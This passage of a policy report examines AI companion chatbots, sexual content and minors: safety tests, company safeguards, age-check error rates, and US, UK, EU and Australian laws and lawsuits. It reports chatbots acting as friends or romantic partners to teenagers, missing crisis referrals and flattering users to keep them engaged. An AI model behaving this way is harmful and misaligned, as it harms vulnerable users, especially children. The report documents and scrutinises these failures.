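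The results also depend on how hard the tester pushes. When Liao and colleagues changed the model that played the user, the overall unsafe rate for the same three companion models ranged from 5% to 19%. A low unsafe rate with a gentle tester therefore does not show that a model is safer than one with a higher rate under a more forceful tester.

The most recent large test of sexual limits for teenagers concerns ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* used more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT kept refusing explicit sexual roleplay, but it still talked like a friend when a supposed teenager treated it as a person, which OpenAI's rules for under-18s are meant to discourage. The institute, part of Common Sense Media, rated the product an unacceptable risk to under-18s,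 largely because of other failures, including missed referrals for users in crisis. Its findings suggest that a large developer can make a model refuse explicit roleplay fairly reliably, but that preventing the friendliness that can make a teenager attached is harder.

### What four companion companies told eSafety

In October 2025, the eSafety Commissioner required Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi to describe their safeguards for the previous three months. Each service ran on several models, and the companies reported which models had filters. The regulator's definition of pornography included sexually explicit chats with children.

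| | Checks user messages for pornography | Checks replies for pornography | Staff responsible for safety | When it finds a user below its minimum age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | On all models | On all relevant models | 37 | Bans or suspends the account permanently |
| Chai | On some models, with no tools on 22% | On the relevant models it hosts, but not on one that a partner hosts | 6.5 | Takes no action |
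| Chub AI | No | No | None | Bans or suspends the account permanently |
| Nomi | On half of its models | On some models, but not its main one | None dedicated, out of 7 staff | Bans or suspends the account permanently |

eSafety did not test these claims, and having a filter does not show that it works. Character.AI reported the most complete safeguards of the four. Yet during the same three months, two campaign groups published the test in which its accounts for children had hundreds of harmful interactions. None of the companies could give eSafety a full set of error rates for its tools. Nomi said it had once measured some of them but no longer kept the figures.

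The percentages are shares of models rather than conversations, so they can understate a gap. Nomi checked neither messages nor replies for pornography on its main in-house model, which may well handle many of its chats. Chub AI said it simply chose models it believed were less likely to produce adult content. It blocked explicit characters in Australia from July 2025, but suggested a way round the block in its notice to users.

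A missing pornography filter is not necessarily a fault on a service for adults. Chai and Chub AI let users switch adult content on, and a filter that blocked all of it would make that option useless. The problem was that children could use the services, because all four companies relied on app-store ratings, users' self-declared ages, or both.

Safeguards also matter when companies train models on their users' chats. Character.AI, Chai and Nomi did this, so a sexual conversation with a child could influence later replies to other people unless the company removed it first. Character.AI and Chai said they screened the chats for child sexual exploitation, self-harm and pornography. Nomi screened them for child sexual exploitation and self-harm.

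The inquiry seems to have led Chub AI to withdraw from Australia and Chai to stop offering free access there in March 2026. Requiring a subscription may deter some children, but it does not verify anyone's age.

### Ways to check a user's age

| Method | What the company uses | Typical errors | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A date of birth or a ticked box | Children can lie; adults rarely have trouble | Very low |
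| Age prediction | How the account behaves over time | Misses children who use it like adults; flags adults who use it like teenagers | The company analyses everyone's activity |
| Face estimation | A selfie or short video | Least reliable for people close to 18 or who look unusually young or old | The company or a contractor handles an image of the user's face |
| Identity document | An official document, often matched to a selfie | Children may use someone else's; some adults have none | Someone handles the user's name, date of birth and document |

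Face estimation has particular trouble with the users who matter most here, because many 17-year-olds look 18. A company can require people to look well over 18, as shops do when they ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. This stops more 17-year-olds but also sends more young adults to another check. An identity document gives an exact date of birth, so errors mostly come from forgeries or people using someone else's document.

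Companies often combine methods. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), ChatGPT's system uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active and how they use the product over time. If the prediction is uncertain, the user gets the teenage version. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds that the system may also use the general topics of conversation. An adult wrongly given the teenage version can keep using it or prove their age to Persona, a contractor, with a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country.

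OpenAI says that Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Keeping identity documents separate from conversations limits the damage if someone breaks into either company. A passport stored alongside sexual conversations would be far more useful to a blackmailer than the email addresses in the Muah.AI breach. Many adults may still dislike having to show their face to talk about sex, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints about this from adults whom ChatGPT had treated as teenagers.

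Age prediction can also mistake minors for adults. The Youth AI Safety Institute registered test accounts as adults and used them over many days. ChatGPT never moved them to the teenage version, even when testers said they were 13 and its replies acknowledged this. The testers were adults, so their accounts may have looked adult in other ways, such as the hours when they were active. But a user's statement that she is 13 is better evidence of her age than the hours when she is active.

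### The 12% error rate

OpenAI's age prediction system at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. This widely repeated figure may be out of date, and it doesn't count adults mistaken for minors. At a 12% error rate, about 12 million of the roughly 100 million teenagers who use ChatGPT each week would pass as adults. OpenAI told the *Journal* that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof.

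An invented example shows how the two errors combine. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, 10% of them held by minors, and its age prediction misses 12% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The 5% is not an estimate of OpenAI's performance.

| | Treated as adults | Treated as minors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 12,000 | 88,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 855,000 | 45,000 | 900,000 |
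| Total | 867,000 | 133,000 | 1,000,000 |

The service would give 12,000 minors the adult version and restrict 45,000 adults. The system classifies 95% of adults correctly, but about 34% of the flagged accounts (45,000 of 133,000) would still belong to adults because they outnumber minors nine to one.

The company could flag accounts more readily. Suppose this halved the share of minors it missed, to 6%, and doubled the share of adults it flagged, to 10%. Then 6,000 minors would still pass as adults, and the service would restrict 90,000 adults, almost half of all flagged accounts. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how easily those adults can prove their age.

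These results also depend on the proportion of accounts held by minors. If it were only 2%, as it might be on an app that is hard for children to join, the original error rates would leave 2,400 minors passing as adults, and about 74% of the flagged accounts would belong to adults. Such an app would have good reason to offer a quick second check before restricting or banning anyone.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s

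In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Nolan reports that the change was due to take effect by 25 November. Until then, the company would limit teenagers to two hours of chat a day and lower the limit as the date approached. It also planned to introduce a new age-assurance system and to offer teenagers other activities, such as making videos and stories with the characters. The company said it was responding partly to questions from regulators.

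Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing Character.AI, called the ban a "good first step" but asked how the company would check ages and protect privacy. Jain also worried about the effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent on their companions. Character.AI gave them almost four weeks' notice and a gradual reduction in access, though that may still feel very short to a teenager who talks to a character every day. Replika had removed erotic roleplay without warning its users.

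There is little evidence about what Character.AI's ban on chat for under-18s achieved. The *60 Minutes* researchers who got in with a false age showed that the check could fail, but not how often it did. In Australia, the company introduced age assurance and ended chat for under-18s only in early 2026, according to the eSafety Commissioner. Its user numbers have fallen since 2025, but competition, bad publicity or other factors could explain this. To measure the ban's effect, researchers would need to follow teenagers who lost access and find out whether they stopped using companions, moved to another app or lied about their age, and how they felt afterwards.

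The ban may have made things worse for some teenagers. Before it, a 15-year-old who gave her real age got a version with stricter filters and fewer characters. Now she has a reason to claim to be 18, and if the age check doesn't catch her, she gets the adult version.

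## What the law requires and what the lawsuits test

Whether a company breaks the law by misjudging a teenager's age or ignoring its own ban on erotica depends on the user's age, where she lives and what kind of claim someone brings. Legislators wrote most of the new rules on companion chatbots to protect children, so an adult like Dana must rely mainly on older, more general law.

### How a company can owe what its chatbot cannot

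Courts can hold a company liable for harm caused by a machine without first deciding that the machine has obligations. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, or that the user was partly to blame.

A user who claims negligence has to show that the company owed her reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. Dana would find the last part difficult to show because US courts are reluctant to award money for distress alone, and feeling jilted by Rowan would probably not be enough.

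Product liability concerns defective designs and missing warnings. The user often does not need to prove that the company was careless. The company may argue that a chatbot is a service, or that its words are ideas and not a product. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive settles part of this argument by treating software as a product. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and covers medically recognised damage to psychological health.

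Consumer protection law, which forbids companies from misleading customers or treating them unfairly, may offer Dana her best claim. If the provider sold her a year's subscription by advertising a partner who would never leave, she could base a claim on the advertisement. State governments can often sue under these laws without proving that a particular person was harmed.

Data protection law limits what a company may do with users' messages, and Italy used it against Replika before any country had a law on companion chatbots. The newer statutes impose specific duties, so enforcing them does not require persuading a judge that a general duty of care covers an unfamiliar product.

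### Statutes and codes

| Law | Who it covers | Sexual content or romance | Penalty | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbot platforms | Reasonable measures against showing known minors sexual images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct | Injured users can claim their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | In force since 1 January 2026 |
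| California SB 1119 | Operators of companion chatbots; most duties apply only if they admit minors | Reasonable measures against obscene material and simulated romance with under-18s | Up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one; harmed children can also sue | Signed; main duties start on 1 July 2027 |
| New York's 2025 law | Operators of AI companions | None; it deals with suicide risk and disclosure | Up to $15,000 a day | In force since November 2025 |
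| New York's 2026 law | Providers of most conversational AI | No sexually explicit output or simulated relationships for under-18s | Up to $25,000 per violation | Signed; starts on 1 January 2027 |
| UK Online Safety Act | Services where users share content, search services and pornography sites | Duties on illegal content, and on keeping pornographic images and video from children | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue | In force; the government promised in February 2026 to extend it to all chatbots |
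| Australia's online safety codes | Online services, including AI companions | Age checks before sexually explicit material or chat | Up to A$49.5 million | In force for AI companions since 9 March 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Providers and business users of AI systems | No rule on consensual erotic chat; bans on harmful manipulation and on making intimate images without consent | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices | Manipulation ban in force since February 2025; image ban since 2 December 2026 |

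### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts customer-service bots, some video-game characters and some smart speakers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that it may be unclear which general-purpose chatbots the law covers.

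Operators must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. The rule on sexual content for minors covers only images and direct statements that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct. A chatbot that wrote a sexual scene with a 13-year-old might not break this rule if it produced no images and did not urge her to do anything herself.

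Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stronger law on 10 September 2026. Its full text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Operators that admit minors will have to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing or simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. The law separately bans "obscene matter", but material is obscene in California only if, among other things, it is patently offensive and has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A mild sexual scene might not be obscene, but a chatbot playing the child's lover would still break the romance rule.

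By default, the chatbot will also have to work without memory of earlier conversations with a child, send no push notifications, and limit use to an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, though the memory rule is looser for those aged 16 and 17. These limits address attachment more directly than a ban on explicit words.

SB 1119 is still milder than some of the alternatives. In 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept children away from any companion foreseeably capable of sexually explicit interactions with them (California Legislature, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2025). He objected that it could amount to banning companions for minors. An earlier draft of SB 1119 (CalMatters, 2026) would have allowed punitive damages and imposed a general duty not to expose minors to unreasonable risk, but legislators removed both provisions. OpenAI supported the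 law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

Large operators must also pay for independent child-safety audits, the first by 2029. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, which probably excludes most dedicated companion apps until then. California may also have no chatbot-specific rule on sexual content for children in the first half of 2027. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors without giving a date, so the deletion would normally take effect on 1 January 2027, but the replacement duties start six months later.

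New York's newest law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), is broader. It covers any generative AI system that people can talk to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", except tools that cannot leave a narrow commercial or technical subject. Its list of twelve kinds of unsafe feature includes output that contains, describes or facilitates sexually explicit conduct, so written scenes count as well as images. The list also includes implying a personal relationship, offering opinions as the chatbot's own, flattering the user, and using personal information the user gave more than twelve hours earlier.

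The state attorney general can ask a court to fine a company or order it to stop the practice or destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law does not expressly let families sue.

*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes the head of Common Sense Media calling New York's law the strongest of its kind in the country. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum warned that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined. The ban on flattery is one example. A chatbot tutor that tells a pupil her essay is excellent may be flattering her or marking it fairly, and a company that fears a $25,000 penalty may stop its chatbot from praising anyone. The sexual-content category is much clearer because it uses a definition from federal criminal law.

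### Other states and countries

JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from a Virginia technology commission, counts 16 states that passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026. Several states modelled their proposals on SB 243. Most proposals required notices that the chatbot is not human, procedures for users in crisis, and extra protection for minors, including limits on sexual content. Some states focused on children because a White House order discouraging state AI laws made an exception for child safety. The commission expects enforcement to be difficult everywhere because attorneys general have many other consumer cases and too few staff.

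Parliament wrote Britain's Online Safety Act for services that carry content between people, so it fits AI companions poorly. It can cover a persona that one user publishes for others, but not necessarily a private chat with a character the company wrote. Its rules on pornography also exclude text-only material, and most erotic roleplay is text. In February 2026 the government promised to make every chatbot provider comply with the Act's duties on illegal content. That would help with child abuse material and intimate images, but lawful sexual text sent to a 15-year-old could still fall outside the rules.

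Australia's codes deal with this problem more directly by requiring companion services that can produce sexually explicit conversation to check users' ages first. The codes still allow adults to have these conversations, but self-declaration is not enough to establish age.

The EU's AI Act barely addresses sex between an adult and a chatbot. Since August 2026, companies have had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Where significant harm is likely, the Act also bans manipulative techniques and the exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, argue that the Act is poorly suited to harms that build up within a relationship. Someone may be secure when she installs an app and become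 vulnerable through months of using it, even if nobody planned this and no single message looks manipulative.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law on companion chatbots. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill, would go further than any state law in the table. It would bar minors from AI companions, require age verification for every companion account, and prohibit chatbots that engage minors in sexually explicit conduct. In August 2026, JCOTS still listed the bill's status as introduced.

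The House has made more progress with a milder package, the KIDS Act, which it passed on 29 June. According to JCOTS, the package would require chatbots to identify themselves as AI, offer minors crisis resources and remind them to take breaks. It would also require age verification on platforms with sexually explicit material. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that differences with the Senate's versions left its future unclear. A Senate committee later approved four bills of its own, some about chatbots, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

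A Senate bill from July would ban romantic chatbot interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). A weak federal law that overrode state laws could leave some children less protected than they are now. The SAFE BOTs Act, a House proposal, would override any state law on the same subjects.

### Court rulings, settlements and fines

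The most important US ruling came in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims, including negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices. Conway dismissed a claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

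Conway treated the app as a product when a claim concerned its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not when it concerned the ideas a character expressed. In a case about sexual roleplay, a family can therefore argue that the company should have kept a 14-year-old out of adult conversations, or should have let users switch off sexual content, without asking a court to decide which sentences a character may write. The distinction is less helpful to an adult whose only complaint is that a scene was disturbing.

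The ruling let the case proceed but did not find anyone liable. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York. The settlements meant that no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other judges may follow the ruling but do not have to.

Kentucky's suit, filed the same month, relies on consumer protection law. JCOTS listed the suit in August and reported no ruling. Character.AI has since filed for bankruptcy, which normally pauses private lawsuits but not a state's action to enforce its consumer laws. Kentucky would still have to collect any money the court awards through the bankruptcy process.

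The largest group of state cases is against OpenAI. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own courts. They say it made ChatGPT agreeable and made it seem compassionate to win users' trust, while misleading people about its safety. They want penalties, damages and changes to the product, as Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports.

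These suits focus more on suicide, violence, delusions and medical advice than on sexual content. The Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the allegations may all predate the version of ChatGPT for teenagers, which has stronger limits on sexual chats. But the states' theory could apply almost unchanged to romantic companions, which also rely on simulated affection to keep people talking. Iowa had already joined a warning to AI companies about sexual conversations with children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025).

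OpenAI responds that it has built age-specific protections and parental controls and is still improving them. None of the eight cases has reached a verdict, but claims of this kind can succeed. JCOTS cites a $375 million verdict New Mexico won against Meta for misleading the public about the safety of its platforms.

The clearest penalty in Europe so far came from Italy's data protection authority, which fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million in 2025, two years after ordering it to stop processing Italians' data. The authority found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for using personal data, had given users an inadequate privacy notice, and had no effective age checks although it said it excluded minors. The authority did not need to prove that a sexual message had hurt anyone, so data protection law can be used quickly against a careless company. However, the fine set no rule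 about what a companion may say.

### The companies' defences

Character.AI argued in the Garcia case that the US Constitution protects chatbot conversations as speech. Software has no right to free speech, but the company said its users have a right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway accepted that the company could raise its users' rights, but was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. In Conway's view, the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

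Other courts may reject that reasoning. People read a chatbot's story much as they read a novel, and a ban on political answers from chatbots would plainly restrict what citizens can learn. The families' better argument is that many of their claims would stand even if everything a chatbot writes counted as speech. A publisher with a right to print erotica can still be liable for falsely advertising it as suitable for children.

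Companies could also claim platform immunity under Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from most claims that treat them as the publisher of information someone else provided. For example, a forum is usually not liable when one user posts a lie about another. But a companion's reply comes from a model that the company runs, so the company may have helped to create it. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Garcia's claims, and the ruling did not decide whether it applies.

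The defence could work better for some parts of a companion than for others. Character.AI could argue that it only hosts the personas its users write, but that argument would be harder to make about a sexual message the model composed months later. If a user edits a reply to make it explicit, as Character.AI says Sewell did, the user wrote the new words, but the company's failure to check his age would still be its own conduct.

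Causation is probably the companies' strongest defence at trial. Early in a case, judges assume that a family's factual allegations are true, so Conway did not have to decide what caused Sewell's death. The research on attachment and loneliness would not have helped a jury much, because an average effect across thousands of users cannot show what happened to Sewell.

Some of the new laws reduce this difficulty. Under SB 1119, California can seek a penalty for each affected child without proving that the chatbot made the child ill. A family that sues must still prove actual harm, and if that harm is emotional, the family must show serious emotional distress.

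Companies also defend themselves by blaming users. Adam Raine, the California teenager Newsom's new law is named after, died by suicide in 2025. When his parents sued OpenAI, the company said he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms. This defence is weak when a company should expect the misuse, such as a teenager lying about his age to reach a sexual character. It is much stronger against an adult who disabled a filter, wrote a violent persona and then complained of violence. Courts in many states can also divide responsibility, so a user's own choices may reduce her compensation without ending her claim.

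### Age checks and lawful adult speech

Erotic roleplay between an adult and a chatbot is legal under all the laws in the table, but rules for children can still make it harder for adults to access. Under New York's law, the clearest example, a company may not offer any of the listed features until it has used an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor. A ticked box saying "I am 18" does not count. If Dana lives in New York, she will have to pass an age check in January before Rowan can flirt with her or claim to be fond of her.

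Critics say age checks burden adults who have done nothing wrong, because some will give up the conversation rather than prove their age and others have no suitable documents. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans did not work for social media. Ambrose says legislators should prefer transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

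Supporters of age verification can point to *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify age. The Court reasoned that states may keep sexual material from children and that the law burdened adults only incidentally. New York has tried to limit that burden by requiring companies to offer more than one method, including one that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. Companies must also normally delete the information immediately after the check.

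*Paxton* supports the sexual part of New York's law much better than the rest. The Texas law in that case applied to sites where more than a third of the material was sexual and harmful to minors. New York's law covers general assistants and requires an age check before a chatbot can express an opinion or remember earlier conversations. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children, because states have no general power to shield children from ideas. A company could argue that a chatbot's opinions are closer to those games than to pornography. JCOTS considered it too early to say whether anyone would challenge the state laws on free-speech grounds.

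California lets companies either use an age signal from the user's phone or app store, or skip the check and give everyone the protections meant for children. The age signal reveals little about the user, but it usually depends on the age someone entered when setting up the device. Skipping the check is excellent for privacy, but adults on such a service could not have erotic roleplay or a romantic chatbot partner.

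A narrower law could require an age check only when a user asks for sexual content or a romantic persona. Dana would still have to prove her age to keep Rowan, but someone who wanted help with a tax form would not. Such a law would need a separate rule for companions that start sexual scenes uninvited, because a check triggered by the user's request would come too late.
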